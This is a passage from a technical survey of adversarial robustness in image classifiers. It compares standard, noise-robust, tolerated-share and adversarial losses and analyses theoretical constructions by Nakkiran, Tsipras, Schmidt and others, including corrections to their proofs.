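Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer an explanation for that closeness in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, and they hypothesize that this set extends in far too many directions. For example, a cat manifold that spreads through nearly all of image space will pass close to any picture of a dog.

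To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and adjust it along the gradient until the network is confident enough. They collect up to a million such images and calculate the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the main directions in which the images differ. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

It is 1 if the images vary in only one direction and n if they vary equally in all n directions. The squared ratio of the weights' l1 norm to their l2 norm has the same form, with the absolute values of the weights in place of the variances.

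An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The sampled images looked like noise to people, but the network was confident about them. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

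Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link to distance with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in n-dimensional space. In each direction where the ellipsoid has no extent, its average squared distance from a random input is 1/6. These contributions add up to (n − d)/6 and shrink to zero as d approaches n. With n = 3,072, the total squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

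The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but even a corner of the cube with ε = 8/255 is only 1.74 from its centre.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. Under the hypothesis, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional sets that are farther from a random image, and both predictions held. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest, and distances from natural images followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for natural images. Only a few classes of the most robust networks gave recognisable samples, such as a deer from a set with a participation ratio of 80.

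The pattern also held on ImageNet, where an ordinary network had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. The hypothesis could have failed on any of this wide range of networks. It also addresses why an image should be close to the regions of unrelated classes, which the linear account leaves out.

The evidence is still a correlation, and the confidence threshold may explain part of it. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A 90% threshold therefore selects unusually extreme inputs for a robust network but typical ones for an ordinary network. This alone could make the sets of inputs above the threshold smaller and more distant for robust networks.

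The relation between dimension and robustness is also loose. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had participation ratios from about 1,400 for dogs to about 3,000 for frogs, so much of the gain in robustness came while the dimension was in the thousands.

A classifier isn't necessarily vulnerable just because the set of inputs it confidently labels +1 has high dimension. If a linear classifier f uses only the first coordinate, and that coordinate is at least 0.3 from the threshold in every example, the adversarial loss at 8/255 is zero. The inputs that f confidently labels +1 can still vary freely in the other 3,071 coordinates, so the dimension of this set is close to the maximum. A linear classifier with equal weights has a set of about the same dimension, but its adversarial radius can be far smaller. For linear classifiers, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ distinguishes the two cases, while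 the dimension of the set does not.

Salvatore and colleagues object to explanations based on linearity because a single step along the signs of the weights is already the worst change for a linear classifier, whereas attacks on networks do better with many small steps. This is a sound objection to the claim that the network's score is linear. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the boundary is flat, because the score can vary in complicated ways between an image and a nearly flat boundary.

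The linear account and the dimension hypothesis can both be right, since the first concerns the shape of the boundary near an image and the second concerns how far each class spreads. Only the linear account makes a quantitative prediction, giving the distance to the nearest error from a measured error rate. The dimension hypothesis gives no formula for any of the three losses, and no experiment has yet tested whether adversarial loss falls when the dimension is lowered directly, without training on attacks.

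## Losses between the average and the worst case

Noise-robust loss gives almost no weight to errors that only a few perturbations cause, while adversarial loss gives full weight to an error that even one perturbation causes. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) report the usual complaints that the average is not robust enough and that the worst case gets too much attention. They suspect that people want something in between. Robey and colleagues wanted a training method that loses less accuracy and takes less computing time than the min-max method, and that has a setting that is easy to interpret.

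### A tolerated share of errors

For a given example, let s be the share of the cube on which f gives the wrong label. Noise-robust loss is the average of s over D. Robey and colleagues instead choose a tolerance ρ and count an example as lost only if s exceeds it:

tolerated-share loss = Pr[ s > ρ ].

In an example with three equally likely inputs, s is 0, 0.5% and 30%, and f is right at every point of the first input's cube. With ρ = 1%, only the third input counts as an error, so the tolerated-share loss is 1/3. With ρ = 0, the second input counts too, and the loss is 2/3. The noise-robust loss is (0 + 0.005 + 0.3)/3, or about 10.2%, and the adversarial loss is 2/3.

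The tolerated-share loss never exceeds the adversarial loss, but it can fall below the noise-robust loss. If s is 0.5% for every input, the noise-robust loss is 0.5% and the tolerated-share loss at ρ = 1% is zero. The tolerated-share loss can also exceed the noise-robust loss, but by at most a factor of 1/ρ, because each example counted as an error has s above ρ. If the noise-robust loss is 0.01%, at most 1% of examples can have s above 1%.

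For 0-1 loss, the tolerated-share loss at ρ = 1/2 need not equal the average, even when the noise is symmetric, contrary to a remark by Robey and colleagues. None of the three inputs has s above one half, so their tolerated-share loss at ρ = 1/2 is zero, while the average is 10.2%. With two labels, the tolerated-share loss at ρ = 1/2 equals the standard loss of the majority-vote classifier, apart from ties.

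For a linear classifier with many weights of similar size, the normal approximation turns the tolerance into a minimum margin. An example counts as lost if

margin < −Φ⁻¹(ρ) · ε‖w‖₂/√3.

With 3,072 weights equal to 1 and ε = 8/255, the minimum margin is 2.34 at ρ = 1% and 4.77 at ρ = one in a million, but an example needs a margin above 96 to be safe from the adversary. The loss therefore approaches the adversarial loss extremely slowly as ρ decreases. By Hoeffding's inequality, an example with margin 48 has s below 10⁻¹⁶⁵, yet the adversary can easily make f misclassify it.

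### Why a tolerance of zero is still weaker than the adversary

At ρ = 0, an example counts as an error only if the set of perturbations that cause a misclassification has positive volume. A single such perturbation is not enough, because uniform noise hits it with probability zero, although an adversary could choose it.

The adversarial loss and the tolerated-share loss at ρ = 0 can differ. For a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an example with margin 3.5, exactly one corner of the perturbation cube reaches the decision boundary when ε = 1. Nakkiran counts a tie as an error, so the adversarial loss on this example is 1. The tolerated-share loss at ρ = 0 is 0, because one corner has no volume.

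The corresponding mathematical operation is the essential supremum, the smallest number that a function exceeds only on a set of volume zero. Robey and colleagues generalise it to the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number that the function exceeds on at most a share ρ of the cube. In finance, the same quantity is called "value at risk". For 0-1 loss, it is 1 if s > ρ and 0 otherwise, which is the tolerated-share rule. It also works for cross-entropy and other losses with many possible values.

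For ordinary networks, the difference between the loss at ρ = 0 and the adversarial loss hardly matters, because, apart from ties, any perturbations that cause errors form a set of positive volume. The difference between ρ = 0 and a tolerance large enough to check by sampling matters much more.

### Smooth alternatives to a threshold

Rice and colleagues use a q-norm, which raises the loss at each point of the cube to the power q, averages, and takes the q-th root:

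( avg_Δ L(f, x + Δ, y)^q )^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the plain average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and the limit is the essential supremum, which equals the maximum over the cube if the loss is continuous. Rice and colleagues exclude 0-1 loss from this equality because it can be 1 on a set of volume zero and 0 elsewhere.

The second family averages exponentials and then takes a logarithm:

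(1/t) · ln( avg_Δ e^(t·L(f, x + Δ, y)) ).

The tilted loss approaches the average loss over perturbations as t falls to 0, and the essential supremum as t grows. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies the same formula with the average over training examples instead of perturbations, so a large t emphasises the hardest examples.

With 0-1 loss, both formulas depend only on s. The loss is 1 on a share s of the cube and 0 elsewhere, and raising 0 or 1 to the power q changes nothing, so the q-norm is s^(1/q). In the exponential average, the wrong points contribute e^t and the others contribute 1, which gives

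(1/t) · ln( 1 + s(e^t − 1) ).

Robey and colleagues train with the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction ρ of the cube where the loss is highest. For 0-1 loss it is min(s/ρ, 1), where s is the fraction of the cube that is misclassified. If s = 0.5% and ρ = 1%, half of the worst 1% is misclassified and the value is 0.5. At ρ = 1 it equals s, which is the noise-robust loss.

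The table gives the values for the three inputs.

| Loss | s = 0 | s = 0.5% | s = 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-robust | 0 | 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.102 |
| Tolerated share, ρ = 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Exponential, t = 10 | 0 | 0.471 | 0.880 | 0.450 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 0 | 0.589 | 0.887 | 0.492 |
| Worst 1% of the cube | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Tolerated share, ρ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
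| Adversarial | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

Robey and colleagues object that q and t have no clear relation to robustness, that the q-norm takes too much computation to use in training, and that the exponential average gives unstable gradients for large t. The first objection is the most serious, because it's hard to say why anyone should want q = 10, while a tolerance of 1% has an obvious meaning.

### Inputs that f gets wrong without noise

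Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, write such losses in one general form, the average of Ψ(s), where Ψ is any function from shares to numbers between 0 and 1. They point out a flaw in the threshold version, the tolerated-share loss. It can be zero even when f mislabels the unperturbed input x, if f is wrong only inside a thin spike that contains x and fills less than a share ρ of the cube.

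Their corrected loss for each example is the larger of the standard loss and Ψ(s). When Ψ is the threshold function at ρ, the average loss is the standard loss plus the probability that f labels x correctly but s > ρ. The second term is a tolerant version of boundary risk.

With Ψ(s) = min(s/ρ, 1), the repaired loss falls to the standard loss as ρ grows without limit, because the second term vanishes. As ρ falls to zero, the lowest achievable repaired loss approaches the lowest achievable adversarial loss. Without the repair, no value of ρ gives the standard loss. Robey and colleagues had presented their method as a bridge between standard and adversarial training, but in general only the repaired version connects the two.

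A threshold also allows a classifier with a strange, finely striped pattern of labels to have zero loss. Suppose two inputs have opposite labels and their cubes overlap in 1% of each cube's volume. With ρ = 0.9%, a classifier can divide the overlap into any pattern of fine stripes, as long as each label gets about half. Each input then has s of about 0.5%, so the tolerated-share loss is zero even though the adversary succeeds on both inputs. Bungert and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they could not prove that a best yes-or-no classifier always exists under the threshold. They do prove that one exists for functions Ψ that rise without a jump and never get steeper, such as min(s/ρ, 1).

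### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All these measures assume a known noise distribution, here the uniform one. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption in the proposal behind the noise generator described earlier. They specify a set of allowed distributions on the cube and score each example by the worst of them:

max over allowed distributions of Pr[ f(x + Δ) ≠ y ].

If the set contains only the uniform distribution, the average of this score is the noise-robust loss. If the set contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same Δ, the average is the adversarial loss, because for each input one of these distributions always produces the worst Δ. Any set that includes the uniform distribution gives a value between these two losses.

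The worst-case loss therefore depends on which noise distributions we allow. Suppose we allow every distribution whose density is at most 100 times the uniform density. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction s of the cube, the worst-case probability of error is min(100s, 1), which is also the average error over the worst 1% of the cube. So we can use a tolerance to represent uncertainty about the noise, as well as a willingness to ignore rare errors.

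The estimate by Wang and colleagues, which they call conservative, depends on how well the search finds the worst noise distribution. They prove that the worst input-dependent noise does at least as much harm as the worst input-independent noise. In their test on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, however, a network kept 84% of its correct answers under the input-dependent generator and 73% under the independent one. The input-dependent search must have missed more harmful distributions, so its figure overestimates the robustness it is meant to bound from below.

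### The claims about accuracy and sample size

Robey and colleagues prove that tolerating even a tiny share of errors can almost remove the gap to the lowest standard loss. They assume a linear classifier, inputs that are normally distributed within each class with the same spread in every direction, and noise drawn uniformly from an l2 ball whose radius is smaller than the distance from the origin to each class centre. For any fixed tolerated share ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, the lowest tolerated-share loss then exceeds the lowest standard loss by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink.

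A random change in many dimensions barely moves the input towards or away from the decision boundary. Suppose n = 3,072, the two classes are equally common, their centres are at distance 2 from the origin, the standard deviation is 1 and the ball has radius 1. The lowest standard loss is then 2.3%. Noise moves the input towards the boundary by more than about 0.042 only 1% of the time, so the tolerated-share loss at ρ = 1% is 2.5%. The adversary can move the input towards the boundary by the full 1, so the adversarial loss is 15.9%.

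When the two classes are equally common, the same linear classifier is the best under all three losses, so choosing it for its adversarial loss doesn't reduce accuracy. The best classifiers differ only when one class is more common than the other. The theorem compares the three losses, and the adversarial loss is higher because the adversary is stronger, so the result doesn't show that training for worst-case robustness reduces accuracy.

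For any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which learning at tolerance ρ = 0 takes a number of examples that grows like log(1/ρ₀). For tolerances between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, a constant number is enough, as in ordinary learning. They don't prove that typical families behave this way.

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that for every ρ, there is a family that is very easy to learn under standard loss, but that no algorithm required to return a member of the family can reliably learn under the tolerated-share loss. The result covers uniform noise in a cube.

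In their construction, all classifiers in the family are wrong on the same region around each of m chosen inputs, and this region fills exactly a share ρ of the input's cube. Each classifier is also wrong on tiny additional regions around some of these inputs, which raise the wrong share above the threshold ρ, so the classifier incurs a loss there. The family contains a classifier for each of the 2^m possible patterns of losses, so the learner cannot infer the losses on some inputs from the losses on others.

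The difficulty disappears if the loss rises gradually with s. Raman and colleagues prove that any family learnable under standard loss is also learnable under min(s/ρ, 1), with a sample size that grows roughly as 1/ρ². Their theorem also covers the exponential average at any fixed t, but not the q-norms of 0-1 loss, whose slope is infinite at s = 0. Another option is to keep the threshold and accept a weaker guarantee, for example by comparing the learner's loss at ρ = 1% with the best classifier's loss at ρ = 0.5%.

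They also prove that, with enough data, the classifier with the lowest adversarial loss on the training set has a tolerated-share loss at most slightly above the lowest adversarial loss in the family, for any noise distribution on the cube. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation in PRBench that adversarial training often improves robustness to random noise as a "free by-product".

### Rare errors and deliberate attackers

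Supporters of intermediate losses argue that worst-case (min-max) training lowers standard accuracy because of a few rare points. Robey and colleagues say that it overcompensates for these points because it treats all perturbations alike. On CIFAR-10, their own method reached 93.8% standard accuracy, compared with 84.4% for min-max training. Their network also classified at least 99% of the noisy copies correctly for 88.6% of the test images, compared with 82.3% for min-max training.

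An attacker, however, looks for exactly those rare points. Under attack, the same network's accuracy was 0.7%, while the min-max network's was 47%. The volume of a wrong region is a poor measure of how hard the region is to find. In the linear example with margin 48, random noise would never produce an error, but anyone who knows the signs of the weights can compute one immediately. The measures built on s ignore the location of the wrong region, so they cannot distinguish an error that is hard to find from one that can be found with a single gradient step.

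Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, tried to combine the two approaches. They generate altered images by noisy gradient steps that favour a high loss and closeness to the original, then give the most extreme images less weight in training. They measure how often random noise fails to fool the network, which they call probabilistic robustness. For a CIFAR-10 network at the highest noise level, this was 80.6% with their method and 77.0% with min-max training. Accuracy under attack was 32.5% with their method and 45.8% with min-max training.

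The paper attributes the fall in accuracy under attack to the reduced weight on extreme images, but accuracy was just as low, at 32.2%, in a control experiment without the weights. Probabilistic robustness in that experiment was 79.8%. Most of the change in both measures must therefore come from the way the method generates images.

Their theoretical guarantee is also more ordinary than it looks. It is a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer under noise, written with a measure of the distance between two distributions. When we expand that measure, the terms that are hard to compute cancel, and the bound becomes

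chance of error ≤ average cross-entropy under noise / lowest cross-entropy at any error.

Improving the bound therefore means training on noisy copies, a technique from 1992. The experiments use a different method, so the bound doesn't explain their results.

The dispute is largely about where the changes come from. For sensor noise, the supporters are right that a wrong region of one part in 10¹⁶⁵ is irrelevant. No positive tolerance is safe against an attacker who can compute gradients. Wang and colleagues also mention unsophisticated attackers who only try random noise. For such attackers, the right tolerance depends on the number of attempts. To keep the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, s must be below about 0.001%, which is a thousand times stricter than a 1% tolerance.

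## Tasks constructed so that the three losses separate

Nakkiran suspected that low adversarial loss can require a more complex classifier than low standard or noise-robust loss, and constructed two tasks to prove it. In both, some simple classifier has low standard and noise-robust loss, but every simple classifier has high adversarial loss. A more complex classifier has low adversarial loss. Because the distribution D is fully specified, we can calculate the losses instead of estimating them.

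### Construction 1: many weak clues

Under D, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each of the n coordinates then equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, independently of the others. The simple classifiers are the linear ones.

One coordinate is barely more informative than a coin toss, but a majority vote over many coordinates is reliable. The vote is the linear classifier with all weights equal to 1. Its margin is the sum of the n terms y·xᵢ, which each have mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and variance 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996. With n = 10,001, the margin has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so

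standard loss ≈ Φ(−200/100) ≈ 2.3%.

Let ε = 1/2. Uniform noise adds a variance of ε²/3 = 1/12 per coordinate and raises the standard deviation to 104, so

noise-robust loss ≈ Φ(−200/104) ≈ 2.7%.

The adversary lowers every margin by εn, or about 5,000. The vote stays correct only if the margin is 48 standard deviations above its mean, which has probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality. The adversarial loss is therefore almost exactly 100%. For much smaller perturbations, it is still 16% at ε = 0.01, 50% at ε = 0.02 and 98% at ε = 0.04.

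Rounding each coordinate to its sign before classifying removes the problem. The original coordinates are all −1 or +1, so a change of less than 1 can't alter their signs, and rounding recovers the original input exactly. The classifier's adversarial loss is then 2.3%, the same as its standard loss. It is no longer linear, but it needs only one extra step per coordinate.

### Why every linear classifier fails

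Other weights might conceivably do better than the majority vote. Nakkiran rules this out with the formula for linear classifiers, by which f withstands the attack only if the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. The mean margin is 0.02·(w₁ + … + wₙ), which is at most 0.02·‖w‖₁. To withstand the attack, the margin must therefore exceed its mean by more than (ε − 0.02)‖w‖₁. For ε above 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality gives

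Pr[ f withstands the attack ] ≤ exp( −(ε − 0.02)²‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²) ).

The l1 norm is never smaller than the l2 norm, so the right-hand side is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2). At ε = 1/2 this bound is 89%, so every linear classifier has an adversarial loss of at least 11%, for any number of coordinates.

A simpler argument gives a better bound. Let r be the share of the total absolute weight on coordinates that push f toward the true label. The margin is then (2r − 1)‖w‖₁, so f withstands the attack only if r exceeds (1 + ε)/2, which is 3/4 at ε = 1/2. Since r is nonnegative and averages at most 0.51, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 3/4 at most 0.51/0.75 = 68% of the time, so the adversarial loss is at least 32%.

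Nakkiran's paper gives the mean of y·xᵢ as 0.01 and states the result for every ε between 0.01 and 1. The mean is 0.02, and the result fails for ε below 0.02. With a million coordinates, for example, the margin of the majority vote has a mean of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. An adversary with ε = 0.015 lowers the margin by 15,000. The mean is then 5,000, still 5 standard deviations above zero, so the adversarial loss is only about 3 in 10 million. The proof is correct if 0.01 is replaced with 0.02.

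### The trade-off theorem

Nakkiran also proves that accurate votes are vulnerable ones. The theorem covers votes over any k of the coordinates, which are the linear classifiers with weights 0 and 1. The losses at ε = 1/2 are:

| Coordinates in the vote | Standard loss | Noise-robust loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| 101 | 42.0% | 42.3% | above 99.99% |
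| 10,001 | 2.3% | 2.7% | almost 100% |

With one coordinate, no allowed change can alter the sign, so the three losses are equal. With three, the margin is 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the adversary can lower it by 1.5. The vote then stays correct only if all three coordinates are correct, which has probability 0.51³ ≈ 13.3%. Adding more pairs of coordinates makes the vote slightly more accurate but, overall, much easier to attack.

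The theorem states that for each ε there is a constant γ such that, for every k,

adversarial loss + (standard loss)^γ ≥ 1.

The proof compares two exponentials. For k equal weights, ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² = k, so the chance of withstanding the attack is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). The vote is certainly wrong if all k coordinates are wrong, so the standard loss is at least 0.49ᵏ. If we choose

γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)),

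the first expression equals (0.49ᵏ)^γ, which is at most (standard loss)^γ.

At ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16 and the bound is loose. For a standard loss of 2.3%, it guarantees only that the adversarial loss is at least 46%, when the true value is almost 100%. The bound is useful because it implies that as the standard loss of these votes approaches zero, their adversarial loss must approach 100%. All three losses are low for the vote with rounding, so the task itself does not impose this trade-off, though someone who had tried only linear classifiers could easily attribute it to the data.

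### Construction 2: an easy clue and a hard question

Rounding adds very little complexity to a classifier, so Construction 1 leaves open whether a robust classifier ever needs to be much more complex than an ordinary one. In Construction 2, the robust classifier must be exponentially more complex.

Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string. The label is +1 if g(z) = 1 and −1 if g(z) = 0. Nakkiran chooses a g that is average-case hard, meaning that every program within some limit on length and running time gets g(z) wrong on at least a fraction δ of all strings, where δ is close to 1/2. The limit must cover length because a program containing a table of all 2ⁿ answers could look each one up quickly.

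Such functions exist because there are far more functions than short programs. Suppose we choose g by tossing a coin for each 100-bit string. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given program beats guessing by one in a million is below exp(−2·10¹⁸). This is so small that almost certainly no program of up to 10¹⁸ bits beats guessing by that much. Nakkiran writes the limit on running time as 2^O(n), which we have to read as 2^(cn) for a small constant c, because a table of size 2ⁿ can store any g.

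The input consists of n copies of an easy clue, εg(z), followed by the bits of z:

x = (εg(z), …, εg(z), z₁, …, zₙ).

It has 2n coordinates, and ε is below 1/2. The task has the three properties Nakkiran wanted.

A classifier averages the first n coordinates and outputs +1 if the average is above ε/2. Its standard loss is zero. Random noise causes an error only if the average of n independent noise terms reaches ε/2 in the wrong direction. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such an error by exp(−n/8) for every ε, which is about 4 in a million for n = 100.

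An adversary can erase the clue by subtracting εg(z) from each copy, which leaves the input (0, …, 0, z). Suppose a program f slightly below the limit were wrong on a fraction of these inputs smaller than δ. We could then compute g by prepending n zeros to z and running f, which contradicts the choice of g. Every program slightly below the limit therefore has an adversarial loss of at least δ, which is close to 1/2.

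A robust classifier nevertheless exists. A perturbation smaller than 1/2 doesn't change what a 0 or a 1 rounds to, so a classifier can round the last n coordinates to recover z, then look up g(z) in a table. This classifier has zero adversarial loss, but its table has 2ⁿ entries.

Nakkiran's informal presentation uses a single copy of the clue and allows any ε below 1, and both choices cause problems. A single clue is either 0 or ε, and uniform noise between −ε and ε pushes it across the threshold ε/2 a quarter of the time. The noise-robust loss is therefore 1/4, and no other threshold lowers it. Averaging n copies solves this. So does a single clue with the values −ε and +ε, because the noise can't move either value past zero, while the adversary can still move both to zero. Allowing any ε below 1 is a problem because an adversary with ε of 1/2 or more can set every bit of z to 1/2, after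 which no classifier can recover the label.

A random g is also unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran concedes. The paper suggests using a g that is hard only for the classifiers in use, such as neural networks up to a certain size. For linear classifiers, parity is hard enough, where g(z) is 1 if z contains an odd number of ones. Counting the ones takes one pass over the string, but every linear classifier is wrong on at least about 46% of 100-bit strings. With this g, linear classifiers have an adversarial loss of at least about 46%, while a short program that rounds the input and counts the ones has a loss of zero.

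### A correction to the formal version

The clue in the version above is easy to spot because its coordinates take different values from those of z. The formal version in Nakkiran's paper hides the clue in pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The first number in each pair, a, is uniformly random, and the second is the fractional part of a + 2εg(z), where ε is below 1/8. Further pairs encode the bits of z in the same way, with a gap of 1/2 for each bit that is 1. Every coordinate is then uniformly distributed, so the clue's coordinates no longer stand out.

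In Nakkiran's proof, when g(z) = 1, the adversary closes the gap between the two numbers in each pair by adding ε to the first and subtracting ε from the second. This fails for pairs that wrap past 1. For example, if ε = 0.1 and a = 0.9, the second number is the fractional part of 1.1, which is 0.1. The adversary then turns the pair into 1.0 and 0.0, whereas the two numbers would have been equal if g(z) had been 0.

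A cheap test exploits this. Let f output +1 if the numbers in some clue pair differ by more than 1/2. When g(z) = 0, no attack can move them more than 2ε apart, which is below 1/4, so f is always right. When g(z) = 1, each pair wraps with probability 2ε, and a wrapped pair still differs by at least 1 − 4ε after any attack, which is above 1/2. The test fails only if no pair wraps. If g(z) is 1 for half of the strings, the adversarial loss is

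(1 − 2ε)ⁿ / 2,

or about 1 in 10 billion for ε = 0.1 and n = 100. The theorem as printed claims that no fast program has a loss much below 1/2.

The proof works if we measure changes around a circle on which 0 and 1 are the same point, like 0 and 12 on a clock. In the example, the adversary then moves the two numbers in each pair to a single point. That point is uniformly random whatever g(z) is, so the pair no longer gives any clue about g(z).

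The simple classifier in the paper needs the same repair. It subtracts the second number from the first and takes the fractional part. When g(z) = 0, noise makes this difference slightly negative half the time, and the fractional part of a slightly negative number is close to 1, so the classifier detects a gap that isn't there. If it measures distances around the circle instead, it makes an error only if g(z) = 1 and noise narrows the gap in all n pairs, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ/2. The version with n copies of the clue needs neither repair.

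### Does a robust classifier exist at all?

Nakkiran's explanation was one of four under discussion in 2018 and 2019. The other three were that no robust classifier exists, that learning one takes too much data, and that finding one takes too much computation.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task for which no classifier is both accurate and robust. The first coordinate equals y with probability 0.95. Each of the others is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a small mean with the same sign as y. If there are 10,000 of these other coordinates and their mean is 0.03·y, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average has a standard loss of Φ(−3), or 0.13%. Uniform noise with ε = 0.06 barely changes that loss. An adversary with the same ε can shift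 every mean to −0.03·y, which raises the loss to 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a loss of 5% under all three definitions.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for any classifier facing this adversary,

robust accuracy ≤ 19 · standard loss,

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A standard loss of 1% therefore implies an adversarial loss of at least 81%. To see why, compare two kinds of input. An attacked example labelled +1 whose first coordinate is right looks exactly like an untouched example labelled −1 whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier must treat the two alike, so whenever it is right about one it is wrong about the other. The attacked kind is 19 times as common, so a classifier can gain at most 19 correct answers under attack for each error it accepts on untouched inputs.

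The weakly predictive coordinates resemble those in Construction 1, but here rounding can't undo a perturbation. In Construction 1 these coordinates are exactly −1 or +1 before they are perturbed, so a shift is detectable. Here they are drawn from a normal distribution, and a shifted value looks as plausible as the original.

Nakkiran rejects this explanation for images because people seem to classify them robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. A network forced to ignore these clues would lose accuracy, even if a perfect classifier existed.

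Measured distances between images favour Nakkiran's view. According to Javanmard and Mehrabi, Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images from different classes in several data sets are farther apart than the usual attacks can move them. Some classifier therefore correctly labels every point in the cube around every image in those sets. But the finding covers only the images already collected, and a classifier that fits them may be wrong about new ones.

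A recent theorem gives some support to the same view for classifiers with no limit on complexity. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the classifier with the lowest adversarial loss to the one with the lowest standard loss. Under regularity conditions on D, the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart, or a constant times √ε if the boundary of the classifier with the lowest standard loss has corners. Minimizing adversarial loss therefore raises standard loss only a little when ε is small.

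For images, ε isn't small enough for the bound to be useful. In the smoother case, the constant is proportional to the number of coordinates, so for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the bound is about 96 times a further constant, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The version of the theorem for finite training sets needs more than ε^(−1.5n) examples, which here is a number with over 6,900 digits. The result shows that robustness and accuracy don't always have to conflict, but it doesn't settle whether they conflict for photographs.

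### Too little data or too much computation

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty of achieving low adversarial loss to a shortage of training data. In its main task, each class is a spherical Gaussian in n dimensions, and the two means are opposite each other. The Gaussians are about as wide as they can be while a single training example is still enough to learn a linear classifier with a standard loss of 1%. For a fixed ε, low adversarial loss requires a number of examples that grows like √n, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial loss close to 1/2, even if it has unlimited time and can choose any classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so the theory predicts that low adversarial loss requires considerably more data, but not an impossible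 amount.

The second task of Schmidt and colleagues contains Construction 1 as a special case. Each coordinate agrees with either the label or its opposite slightly more often than not, and the learner has to find out which. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for low adversarial loss than for low standard loss. With rounding, a single example is enough for both. Schmidt and colleagues had thus found the same solution as Nakkiran, but they studied how many training examples are needed, while Nakkiran studied the classifier's complexity. The two explanations overlap here because a richer family of classifiers removes the need for more data.

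*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) limits how much a shortage of data can explain. It shows that if a list of candidates contains a robust classifier for every possible version of the task, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With 2ⁿ candidates, the number of examples needed is therefore proportional to n. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest adversarial loss on the training set, which can take exponentially long.

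The stronger theorem is new and comes from *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026). It shows that, for every set of allowed changes, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning needs in the worst case over all distributions. That worst-case number is proportional to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

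This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, because their task is unusually easy without an adversary. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is about n, so some distributions require about n examples even for ordinary learning. The bell-shaped clouds require one example without an adversary and about √n with an adversary, which is still fewer than n.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee compares the learner with the best member of the family under attack. If the family is too simple, as the linear classifiers are in Construction 1, even the best member performs poorly and the guarantee is weak. Their algorithm finds the most robust member for every possible subset of the training set and returns a majority vote of these members instead of a single member. Earlier work had shown that for some families of VC dimension 1, no learner that has to return a member can succeed. So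 even here, robustness can require a more complex classifier than the ones in the original family.

Bubeck and colleagues favour a computational explanation. They construct a task that a linear classifier solves easily without an adversary, and for which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier, but that robust classifier is hard to find. They hide two well-separated distributions in a few random directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian, which they match so closely that simple averages over the data reveal almost nothing. Any algorithm that learns only from such averages, as gradient descent and most other common training methods do, needs exponentially many of them.

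Bubeck, Lee and colleagues then removed the restriction to averages in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). They base the difficulty on a standard cryptographic assumption, and their robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs.

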